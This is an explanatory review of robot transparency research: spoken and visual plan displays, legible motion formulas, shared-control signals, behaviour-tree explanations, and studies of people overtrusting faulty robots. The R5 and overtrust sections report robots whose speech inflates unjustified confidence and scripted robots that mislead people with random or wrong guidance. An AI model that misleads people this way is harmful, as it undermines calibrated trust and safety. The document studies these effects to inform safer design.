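Disclosure can make a machine seem less alive. In a study from *AI governance through a transparency lens*, a thesis by Theodorou, people saw an autonomous vehicle as significantly more mechanical when they learned more about the case after an incident. The vehicle faced a moral dilemma, so the result is a weak guide to how people will see a service robot, but it suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on what designers reveal and when.

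### The muttering robot and the bee

A screen is of little help to people who aren't looking at it, and many robots don't have one. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, therefore made R5 speak its plan aloud as the plan ran. People understood the robot significantly better when it spoke, and the improvement was about as large as with the visual display. Speech had no significant effect on how they felt about the robot, though it may have made them slightly more positive.

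Speech conveys much less than a display. R5's planner runs eight cycles in the second it takes someone to say two or three words, so a talking robot must leave out most of what the planner does, and a designer has to choose which events to mention. Someone who misses a remark also can't look back at it, whereas a drive on the ABOD3 display keeps glowing for a while. The spoken commentary still worked about as well as the display, which suggests that people got most of the benefit from a few basic facts, such as that the robot was looking for humans.

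The first two experiments were small, and everyone in the second had chosen to visit a science centre. Wortham therefore ran further experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which gave larger samples from many countries. Seeing or hearing the plan still improved accuracy significantly, so the result clearly isn't limited to the residents of one English city. But Wortham goes too far in describing it as a robust result about humans in general, since people who do paid tasks online are presumably more comfortable with technology than many of the older adults who might live with a care robot.

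The thesis also describes a worrying side effect of speech. Hearing R5 talk made people who watched it on video far more confident that they understood its behaviour. The original visual display, also tested on video, raised the share of people who said they understood the robot's objective only from 68% to 74%, although their accuracy nearly doubled. If speech and a display improve understanding by about the same amount, some of the extra confidence that speech adds is unjustified.

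Wortham suggests that people may be "more easily deceived by talking robots than silent ones". One possible reason is that people are used to believing what others say about themselves. Another is that people have to work out a diagram, which may remind them how much they haven't understood. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but the effect matters for safety because people who wrongly think they understand a robot may be less likely to keep their distance than people who know they don't.

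Finally, Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on R5 and left its behaviour almost unchanged. People found the bee more intelligent and more likeable than the bare robot. They also described it more accurately, which is surprising because the cover gives no clue that the robot is searching for humans. Wortham suggests that people may have watched the bee more closely. But they paid less attention to the information about its plan, which therefore improved their accuracy less than it did for the bare robot.

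The bee's shape had nothing to do with what the robot could do, but it helped people understand the robot and also led them to overestimate its intelligence. This complicates the advice that a robot's shape should match its abilities. A designer who adds both a charming body and an informative display also can't expect the full benefit of each, because people have to divide the same few minutes of attention between them.

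Even with a display or a voice naming what the robot was doing, people's accounts were at most 59% accurate, with the rest wrong or missing. The robot had only six drives, and there were no distractions. Better labels or a minute of explanation might have raised the figure, since Wortham and colleagues deliberately explained nothing. But nobody explains a robot to people who pass it in the street, so the figure may be optimistic for them.

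### Three ways to measure understanding

Researchers can ask people whether they understand a robot, or ask them to explain its behaviour or predict what it will do. The R5 experiments show that the first two methods can give different answers. Half the science centre visitors who saw the robot without the display said they understood what it was trying to do, but the average explanation in that group earned less than a third of the marks. The comparison isn't exact, because the yes-or-no question covered only the robot's objective, while the marks also covered its lights and the researcher's actions. In the video study, a researcher who measured only whether people felt they understood the robot would have concluded that the display had almost no effect.

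Rating scales are the most convenient method, and until recently researchers mostly made up their own. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) used responses from 1,223 people to develop a standard scale called TOROS. People rate their agreement with 26 statements, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me", from 1 to 7.

Angelopoulos and colleagues began with 64 statements covering four aspects of transparency: explainability, legibility, predictability and whether the robot helps people build a mental model of how it works. They used factor analysis to group statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. This produced only three groups, which they called Illegibility, Explainability and Predictability. Statements about general understanding, including the one about mystery, ended up under Illegibility, so TOROS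 uses "legibility" more broadly than roboticists usually do.

To test the scale, the researchers showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. Different versions made the robot high or low in explainability, legibility and predictability. Each change affected its own score in the expected direction, but the changes also affected the scores for other qualities. Making the robot more explainable raised its Predictability score by more than making it more predictable did. This suggests that a robot which explains itself well will seem easier to predict, whether or not it is. It doesn't prove that people can't tell the two qualities apart, because the changes may not have been equally strong.

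A second experiment, with 901 people, used videos of Pepper and versions of the scale in English, German and Italian. The division of the statements into three groups fit the answers in each language, though less well in German. People seem to use the scale differently in different languages, so researchers shouldn't compare average scores directly between languages.

TOROS measures perceived transparency, as its developers make clear, and none of its statements has a right answer. The person who expected R5 to throw something into the bucket could sincerely agree that "It is clear to me what the robot does". A talking R5 would probably score very well, even among people who had misunderstood it. The scale is useful for finding out whether a robot confuses people or puts them off, but it shouldn't be the only evidence that they understand the robot.

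Written accounts of a robot's behaviour, like those in the Bath experiments, can be marked right or wrong. They can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to ask about, such as the one about the bucket. But the marks depend on the marker and on how well people write. Someone may have a good practical sense of what a robot will do and be unable to put it into words.

Prediction tasks avoid that problem. A researcher stops the robot or the video partway through, asks what will happen next, and compares the answer with what the robot does. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case, in which a person has to tell what a humanoid is pointing at. Prediction is also closest to what matters for safety, because a bystander who knows that the arm is about to extend can move out of its way without knowing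 why it will extend.

*Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) for Robot's Behaviour Legibility*, by Rossi, Coppola and colleagues, presents a related test. They adapted it from a psychological test in which people arrange pictures into a story, which shows how well they can infer what the characters are thinking. In the robot version, the researcher cuts a video of a robot into clips, and participants arrange them in the order they think the events happened.

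In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi give viewers up to 6 points for putting the clips in the right order. The first and last clips earn 2 points each if they are in the right place, and the clips in between share the remaining 2. Short questions about the robot's intention and the viewer's expectations are worth up to 2 more, for a maximum of 8. With four clips, someone who swaps only the middle two earns 4 of the 6 points for order, while someone who orders the clips at random earns 1.5 on average.

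Nair and colleagues used the test to compare kinds of explanation in videos of a robot handling a folded cloth. People who got no explanation averaged 6.63 out of 8, those who got short explanations averaged 7.19, and those who got detailed ones throughout averaged 5.75. None of the differences was statistically significant, and some groups had fewer than ten members after the researchers removed people who failed the quality checks. People also scored high without an explanation, which left little room for one to help.

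The high scores point to a limit of the test, because viewers can put events in order without knowing why they happened. They can easily work out, for example, that a robot picks up a cloth before it puts it down. Clips of R5 would be harder to arrange because its drives can interrupt each other in almost any order, so a viewer who got the sequence wrong might still have understood the robot well.

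Neither of the Bath questionnaires asked people what R5 would do next, but such a question would be easy to add. A researcher could pause the film at twenty points, ask each viewer what the robot will do next and how sure they are, and check the answers against the plan trace, which records the planner's activity to the millisecond. If viewers who were 90% sure were right only 60% of the time, they would be overconfident by 30 percentage points. Running the same test with a silent robot, a talking one and one with a printed list of drives would show whether each version helps people predict R5's actions or only makes them more confident.

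## Do signals of intent and explanations help people act around a robot?

People coordinate better with a robot that makes its next goal clear early, through its movement or a simple display. Information beyond the goal seldom helps further, and long spoken messages can distract busy people. Most of the evidence comes from people working with a robot, so it is a weaker guide to how passers-by will react.

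### Predictable and legible movement

A robot can signal its goal without extra equipment by changing the path it takes. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, expressed this idea mathematically, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, developed it into a method for planning movements. The method relies on a finding from psychology that people expect others, including robots, to act efficiently.

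The method gives every path a cost, C, which is low if an observer would think the path efficient. The cost could simply be the path's length. In their own examples, Dragan and Srinivasa mostly add up the squared speed over the whole movement, which favours smooth, direct paths. Someone who knows the goal expects the cheapest path, so predictability falls as the cost rises:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

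Someone who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the part of the movement they have seen. If the robot has moved from its start, S, to its current position, Q, the probability of each possible goal G is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The formula compares the cost of reaching G via the robot's actual path with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less likely if the robot's path so far is a detour on the way to it.

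Legibility is the probability of the true goal, G*, averaged over the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that clarity about the goal counts for more early in the movement. Any movement reveals its goal by the end, but by then the information is of little use.

### Two cups side by side

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but Ben, who is watching, thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target. Let the cost be one unit for every 5 cm of path (an invented figure). The path so far has the same cost whichever cup is the target, so it cancels out, and only the hand's progress towards each cup matters.

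On the direct path, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup at the halfway point and 25 cm from the left-hand one. It began equally far from both, so it has made 4.4 cm more progress towards the right-hand cup, which gives:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4.4 ÷ 5)) ≈ 71%

If the hand swings up to 15 cm to the right of the midline before curving back, it is still 20.6 cm from the right-hand cup at the same moment, but 32 cm from the left-hand one, and the probability rises to 91%.

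| Progress through the reach | P(right), direct path | P(right), exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 58% | 77% |
| Halfway | 71% | 91% |
| Three quarters | 88% | 96% |

Weighting these figures by the time remaining gives a legibility of about 0.63 for the direct path and 0.76 for the exaggerated one. The exaggerated path is about 5 cm longer, so its predictability score is about 35% of the direct path's.

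The robot's planner starts from the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This produces the exaggerated swing without anyone having to program it. But exaggeration doesn't always help. If there were a third cup between the other two, the direct path to it would be the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for one of the others. Dragan and Srinivasa also show a case in which the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. If the obstacle were a person, the robot would need a separate limit on how close it could go.

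### How far should a robot exaggerate?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a measure that combined speed with accuracy, they averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Random guessing would score 2.5.

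The formula for predictability worked less well. HERB's supposedly predictable reach matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One person expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. People who have never seen a robot like HERB apparently don't share the same idea of what is efficient for it, so a designer can't expect one cost function to suit everyone.

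The legibility score can also sometimes keep rising however far the robot's hand swings out, because the formula includes only the listed goals as possible explanations for the motion. A real observer may decide that the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling on the path's cost and tested a range of ceilings with 297 people. Legibility rose with the ceiling up to 40 and then stopped improving, even at 320.

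In a follow-up, 90 people watched half of a movement and then guessed the robot's goal. They were more confident, and more often right, after a moderate swing than after a direct reach or an extreme swing. The extreme swing also made them more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

Working with a robot is different from guessing its goal from a video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to collect the ingredients from bins of the same colour. Anyone who could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for could start collecting sooner.

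Each person worked with three versions of the robot, in a sequence that varied. One moved legibly, one predictably, and one "functionally", meaning it reached the cup without hitting anything but might twist and turn on the way. All the movements took the same time. The researchers were mainly interested in the third of the four orders, when the cups were far from the robot and close together.

On that order, people worked out the right cup 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were slowest with functional movement, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers chose the least legible of several generated paths to see what happens when functional movement misleads people. When the cups were far apart, legible movement had no advantage because predictable movement was already clear enough.

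Legible movement did not significantly shorten the whole task, although 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with it. Some people who guessed the right cup early kept looking back at the robot to check, and lost part of the time they had gained. They might have stopped checking with practice, but each person filled only four orders with each version.

Twelve people preferred the legible robot but felt no safer with it than with the predictable one. Most were surprisingly willing to work while the functional robot's arm was moving erratically, though a few leaned back or carried their ingredients round it in a curve. Some thought the functional robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them, but its arm twisted only because its planner tries random positions until it finds a route.

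People also rated the legible movement as slightly more predictable than the direct one, and some called the direct reach inefficient. In an online follow-up, other people watched the movements without having to infer a goal, and they chose the direct reach as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. So people seem to call a movement "expected" when it has made their task easier.

Dragan and colleagues suggest using legible movement only for ambiguous tasks that need coordination. If people are close to the robot but don't need to know its goal, the direct path is better because it is less likely to startle them.

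### Lights, projected paths and gaze

A robot can also signal its intentions with lights, by projecting its route onto the floor, or by turning its head or eyes towards where it is about to go. Research mostly uses visual cues. Of the 71 papers in *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction*, 49 used them, 20 used speech and six used touch. But explanations commonly came from something external to the robot, so a passer-by would often not see them.

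Lights are cheap and visible from a distance, but people have to know what they mean. A flashing light on a robot's left side could mean that it is turning left, that it has a fault or that people should keep away. Few observers could have guessed that R5's flashing lights were an invitation to walk around in front of it.

A projected path needs less interpretation because it marks the floor the robot will cross. But a purely reactive robot like R5 has no route to project. If a robot replans every second, the line may jump while someone is stepping over it. Projections are probably also hard to see in sunlight.

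People know how to follow another person's gaze, so a robot that turns its head before its body should be easy to predict. But eyes also suggest that the robot can see whatever it is facing, so a designer who adds them should make sure the robot can detect a person wherever the eyes appear to look.

### Showing one goal or every guess

A controlled comparison of visual and spoken signals comes from shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software tries to help. The software guesses which object the person wants and blends its own movement with theirs:

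movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The value of α, between 0 and 1, rises with the software's confidence in its guess. If α is 0.7 and the guess is wrong, the arm moves mostly towards the wrong object, and the person has to work against it without knowing why it is moving that way.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people use such an arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They compared four ways of revealing the software's guesses:

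- a tablet that drew a box round the object the software thought the person wanted
- a tablet that drew boxes round all the candidates, with a confidence score for each
- a voice that named the new object whenever the guess changed
- a voice that gave the confidence score of every candidate above 40%.

Everyone also used the arm without any of these signals. The software inferred goals and blended movements the same way throughout, so any difference had to come from how people responded to the signal.

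With each of the four signals, the software's guess matched the person's real goal for significantly more of the time than with no signal. The guess also changed significantly less often. Belsare and colleagues call these changes "corrective inputs", although they did not directly count the person's corrections. Their explanation is still plausible. A person who sees the arm heading for the wrong bottle can push the joystick more clearly towards the right one, and the software then settles on it.

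Showing all the candidates did not significantly improve alignment or reduce switches compared with showing one. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. The detailed voice is also a poor test of full disclosure, because at most two candidates can have a confidence above 40%. The tablet did show every candidate, but coordination still did not measurably improve.

A likely reason is that the extra information rarely changed what people should do. Someone who wants the cup and sees that the software has picked the bottle needs to steer towards the cup, whether the bottle's score is 60% or 90%. The score might indicate how hard the arm will resist, but people can feel that while using the joystick. More information would be useful if it helped them choose between responses, for example by showing that the software hadn't detected the cup and that steering wouldn't help it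 guess correctly.

People's preferences depended on the task. For the shelves, 13 of the 25 preferred the tablet showing all the candidates, and six chose the single box. For the cluttered recycling table, 12 chose the single box and four wanted all the candidates. One person enjoyed seeing the confidence scores in the first task but never looked at them in the second. People can ignore what they don't need on a tablet, which may be why the extra boxes did no measurable harm.

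A voice is harder to ignore. Nobody chose the detailed voice as their favourite for the shelves, and only two people did for the recycling. At 2.5 words a second, a sentence giving the scores for a bottle and a cup takes about eight seconds, and the software's choice may have changed before the sentence ends. A few people preferred the brief voice because it let them keep their eyes on the arm.

These results apply most directly to people operating a robot. The participants came from a university campus, and the researchers have not yet tested the signals with people with motor impairments, who are among the main intended users of such arms.

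### Generating an explanation from a behaviour tree

A display of the robot's goal doesn't explain why the robot has stopped pursuing it. A robot controlled by a behaviour tree can work this out from the tree itself, because each condition sits beneath the task it serves. Here is a simplified tree for the tea robot:

```
Fallback: serve Ana's tea
    cup on table?
    Sequence: deliver the cup
        Fallback: holding cup? / grasp cup
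        Sequence: get to the table
            way clear?
            drive to table
        put cup down
```

Suppose a chair blocks the robot while it is carrying the cup. A program could generate an explanation as follows:

1. It lists the conditions that failed in the latest tick, which are "cup on table?" and "way clear?".
2. It discards "cup on table?", because that failure is only the reason for making the delivery. The failure of "way clear?" is the one that stopped the sequence.
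3. It climbs the tree from "way clear?" to "get to the table", then to "deliver the cup" and "serve Ana's tea".
4. It puts the labels into a ready-made sentence, such as "I have stopped because the way to the table isn't clear. I am bringing Ana's tea."

How far up the tree the explanation should go depends on the listener. Ana ordered the tea, so she needs only the first sentence. Ben has just come in, so he also needs the second. The same method can explain an action that looks strange. If the robot turns back to the counter, the program can find that "holding cup?" has become false and report that the robot has dropped the cup.

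The explanation can only be as specific as the tree. The condition "Way clear?" doesn't mention a chair, so the program would need the sensor data behind it to tell Ana what to move. An explanation can also describe the robot's decision accurately and still be wrong about the world. If dirt on a sensor makes the robot detect an obstacle that isn't there, it will accurately report why it stopped, and Ana will look for a chair she can't find. It would be better to say that the sensor has detected something, which would give her a reason to check the sensor too.

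Researchers seldom test whether explanations match what happened inside the robot. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, assessed eight studies related to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. None examined whether the information given to people reflected the robot's actual reasoning. Several of the eight were mainly about how people see robots, so this gap is unsurprising. Bauer and colleagues suggest behaviour trees as one way to make explanations more faithful.

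Findings on the content of explanations are mixed. One study found that explanations at several levels of detail helped people understand the robot, while another found that explanations don't always improve understanding or decisions. Explanations from a tree are easy to give at several levels, because the program can start with the failed condition and add the task above it if the person asks.

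Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, warns that a robot is a hazard if it overwhelms people with status information or distracts them with badly timed alerts. If the tea robot announced every failed condition, it would start talking whenever someone crossed its path, even if the path cleared before it finished speaking. A designer could make it wait to explain a stop until the stop has lasted two seconds. But a warning that the arm is about to move has to come before the movement, so warnings and explanations need different timing rules.

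### Teaching people how the robot works beforehand

Another approach is to teach people how a robot makes decisions before they use it. In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) tested this with 81 people and a simulated robot. They had found earlier that people without technical training struggled to follow state machines, so they built a simpler controller. Each behaviour has preconditions, such as being able to see a person, and may have to wait for another behaviour to finish. The robot runs one behaviour at a time and puts urgent groups of behaviours first, much as a POSH planner does with its drives.

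People had 30 minutes to teach the robot the names of three areas in a flat. They had to move a figure into the robot's view, type a command to make it follow, lead it to an area and type another command when they arrived. Everyone first watched a video about the controller that lasted more than eight minutes. Some people then programmed the necessary behaviours in a guided tutorial, and some saw a live display of the controller during the task. Afterwards, the researchers tested what everyone knew.

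| Group | People | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 20 | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% |
| Programming tutorial | 20 | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 60% |

The tutorial improved people's knowledge of the controller, but they were no more likely to complete the task. Many who took it spent too long on the programming or never finished it. The live display had no measurable effect on knowledge, yet the group that had only the display did best on the task. That group was small, so its lead could be due to chance, but the display may have helped people act at the right moment without teaching them anything they could recall in a test. Among those who completed the task, people with a display were also slightly less likely to lose the robot's attention by moving the figure out of its sight, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

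People who completed the task knew more about the controller than those who failed. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that such knowledge improves interaction, but successful interaction could also improve knowledge, because someone who gets the robot to respond has more chance to learn how it works. Every group saw the video, so the study can't show whether the video helped.

Some of the people who failed chatted to the robot as though it were a chatbot that would always answer. Others got it to follow them to the right place but never gave the second command, so it learned nothing. A short prompt on arrival could have prevented that second mistake without teaching them about preconditions.

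People who saw the robot as more humanlike were less likely to succeed. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that these people expected it to be as flexible as a person. But the paper gives the p-value as 0.052 in one place and 0.016 in another, so the result may not be statistically significant by the usual threshold. Failure could also have changed how people saw the robot.

### Displaying what a robot has heard

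A robot may also show what it has perceived. By default, the humanoid robot Pepper uses a tablet on its chest to display a transcript of the speech it has detected. The text appears about 200 milliseconds after the person stops speaking, before Pepper responds. In principle, this lets people catch a mishearing before the robot acts on it.

Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, found drawbacks to showing people a transcript of what the robot Pepper had heard. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures as conversations went on. In two video extracts that Rudaz and Licoppe analysed in detail, people accepted something Pepper said or did as a sensible response until they saw from the transcript that it had misheard them. They then treated the same response as a mistake, which could happen even with a handshake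 that had gone smoothly.

Two extracts are enough to show that transparency can create a problem in a conversation that was going well, but not how often this happens. People don't usually know exactly which words another person has heard, and they judge whether they have been understood by what that person does next. When they can see a transcript, they can start checking the robot's speech recognition word by word instead.

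Whether a robot should show or repeat what it has heard depends on what it is about to do. If Pepper mishears a greeting and still holds out its hand, the error does no harm, and pointing it out only makes the handshake awkward. If a care robot hears "I've taken my tablets" when its user said "I haven't taken my tablets", the user needs to know before the robot cancels the reminder. A robot could do this just for actions where a mistake would matter, but its software would have to recognise them.

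### Signals for people who have only seconds

Passers-by can't use most of these methods. Walker treats bystanders as a separate group of users with their own needs, and points out that training people isn't feasible for every robot. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second notices a delivery robot 8 metres away, coming towards them at 1 metre per second. They will meet in about three seconds, which is time for only seven or eight words even if the robot starts talking at once, and the pedestrian needs some of that time to step aside.

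The pedestrian mainly needs to know which side the robot will pass on. Legible movement suits this case because there are only two possible answers. The robot can move well over to one side while it is still several metres away, so that the pedestrian sees a clear move instead of a gradual drift. People don't need to share the robot's language or learn a code to understand the signal. But in the experiments, people were paying attention to the robot and knew which objects it might be reaching for. A pedestrian looking at a phone may miss even a wide swerve, so the robot must also be able to stop.

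Pedestrians may also see the same movement from different angles. A sideways shift is obvious to someone straight ahead but harder to notice from the side. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, describe earlier methods that calculate legibility from the observer's viewpoint, including for more than one person. Their method trains a neural network to estimate how observers will interpret a movement. It could learn from people's guesses about a robot's goal, but they tested it only in simulation, on scores from existing formulas.

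A light or a short sound can reinforce what people infer from a robot's movement, provided it always means the same thing. It is most useful when the robot is standing still, because people then have no movement from which to infer its next goal. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb could flash a light just before it sets off, much as Digit 5 signals that it is about to move. Speech is more useful once the robot has been stuck for a while and someone has stopped to look at it. For example, a robot blocking a doorway could ask that person to move a bicycle that is in its way.

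## Does transparency lead people to trust a robot by the right amount?

Transparency can stop people from losing trust in a robot just because it does something unexpected. There is much less evidence that it lowers their trust in an unreliable robot. Most studies test whether an explanation raises trust, but higher trust is only desirable if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

### Trust, reliance and stakes

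*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) describes trust calibration as a continual adjustment towards the level of trust that a robot's actual reliability justifies. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what a person does, such as following a robot or letting it carry hot tea past a child.

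| | The person relies on the robot | The person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable robot** | The person gets useful help | Undertrust: the person does without the help, or wastes time checking |
| **Unreliable robot** | Overtrust: the person may come to harm | The person avoids the harm |

A design that makes people trust robots more in general increases their trust in bad robots as well as good ones. A warmer voice, for example, might persuade more people to accept a good robot's help but also to follow a bad robot. A study that finds only an increase in trust therefore hasn't shown that the design is safer.

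How reliable a robot needs to be also depends on the stakes. Suppose it succeeds with probability r, success brings a benefit b, failure does harm h, and refusing costs nothing. On average, relying on the robot is worthwhile when:

r > h ÷ (b + h)

If the tea robot delivers 95% of its cups without a spill, and a spill on an empty table is about as bad as a delivery is good, the threshold is 50% and Ana should let it serve her. If she has a baby on her lap and a spill would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and she should fetch the tea herself even though her estimate of the robot's reliability is the same.

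### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots involved a mock fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room (*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

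While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door to find the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers tried other kinds of failure on the remaining volunteers. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

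Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, concluded that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do". The team also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

This striking result doesn't prove that earlier faults make no difference, because only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform badly. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 refused. People also had some reason to follow it. The hallway they had used was full of smoke, so it made sense to leave by another route even without a robot, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still know where the fire exits are. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because nobody could see a way out there.

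By contrast, Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes this type of test, in which people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide.

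*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase overtrust because frightened people hand responsibility to the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) similarly argues that people in an emergency are tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. If so, calm laboratory tests will underestimate overtrust in the situations where it is most dangerous.

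A later experiment found people about as willing to follow a robot. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* reports that researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning while a robot offered to lead people to a more distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and reported that 95.28% followed. (That percentage fits 101 out of 106 people, so the researchers presumably left a few out.) But following a robot is overtrust only if the robot doesn't deserve that trust, and most people would want about this many evacuees to follow a working evacuation robot.

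### Odd requests and random advice

People also comply with faulty robots when there is no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to have much effect on whether they complied. The type of request mattered more, such as whether its effects could be undone.

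Judging by a questionnaire alone, these people would have seemed to adjust well to the faults, but their behaviour suggests they didn't. Compliance in an experiment isn't always a sign of trust, though. Some may have assumed the researchers wanted them to do as the robot asked, or that nobody would let a request do real damage. Considering whether an action can be undone is also sensible, because it limits the harm from a robot of unknown reliability.

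It is hard to say how much someone should have trusted a home robot that made an odd request. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by making a robot disagree with people at random. In two experiments, people tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, then heard whether the robot agreed. They should have ignored its disagreement, which contained no information, but they reversed their own judgements. They also trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one, which was another error because both disagreed at random.

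People don't defer to robots about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, people often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, even when they agreed with it. None mentioned following it blindly, but few people would say that about themselves. Those who reversed their judgements in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments might also have said that they made up their own minds.

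### Pepper's mistakes

When a robot's advice is visibly bad, people rely on it less. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with the humanoid robot Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the rest it said the same things without moving.

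Each man chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He then ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

The expressive robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half in the faulty session, and trust in both versions dropped sharply. The researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that errors made people especially suspicious of the expressive robot. According to Drexel University, the loss of trust affected people's decisions only with the expressive robot.

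A well-calibrated person should rely less on a robot that talks nonsense. The men in this study were better placed to judge the robot than the people in the smoke-filled building, because they had time to think, already had an opinion of their own, and the fault was in the advice itself. Someone watching a robot point down a corridor can't tell from the gesture whether the direction is right.

The difference in how much people trusted the two Peppers is harder to justify, because both gave the same advice and made the same errors. Gestures and eye contact made one robot more engaging without showing how reliable it was.

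The study was limited to men. The faulty session also always came last in the main sequence, so some of the drop could reflect tiredness or boredom. Levels of oxytocin in saliva, a hormone associated with bonding, rose when Pepper made mistakes. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign of vigilance, but checks that included a different session order gave only weak support for the pattern.

Studies in this area often use a hidden operator to control the robot. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers rarely examine how trust develops with a fully autonomous robot. A script ensures that every participant sees the same mistakes, but only mistakes that someone anticipated. People may find it harder to adjust their trust when a robot fails in ways that neither they nor its designers expected.

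### Explaining a change of route

None of the experiments described so far tested whether transparency helps people calibrate their trust. Kox and colleagues came closer by having a robot depart from an agreed plan, with or without an explanation. Their 82 participants, mostly students, carried out a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a supply drop on time while counting red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

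In a training mission, the robot led everyone across a bridge, as planned. In the second mission, it left the route and headed towards a riverbed. It did this silently for half the participants, while for the others a computer voice gave regular updates and explained the change: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up."

Participants then read on the screen that the team had either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or met quicksand and failed the mission. They rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale before and after the turn, then just before the outcome and after it.

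Trust in the silent robot fell when it turned off the route, while trust in the robot that explained itself stayed stable. The gap between the two groups was 1.2 points immediately after the turn and 0.8 points at the end. But the explanation made little difference to how much failure reduced trust or how much success raised it. At the end, the gap between success and failure was 1.6 points, twice the gap between explanation and silence. By these figures, a robot that said nothing and succeeded finished about 0.8 points ahead of one that explained itself and failed, though that difference was not statistically significant.

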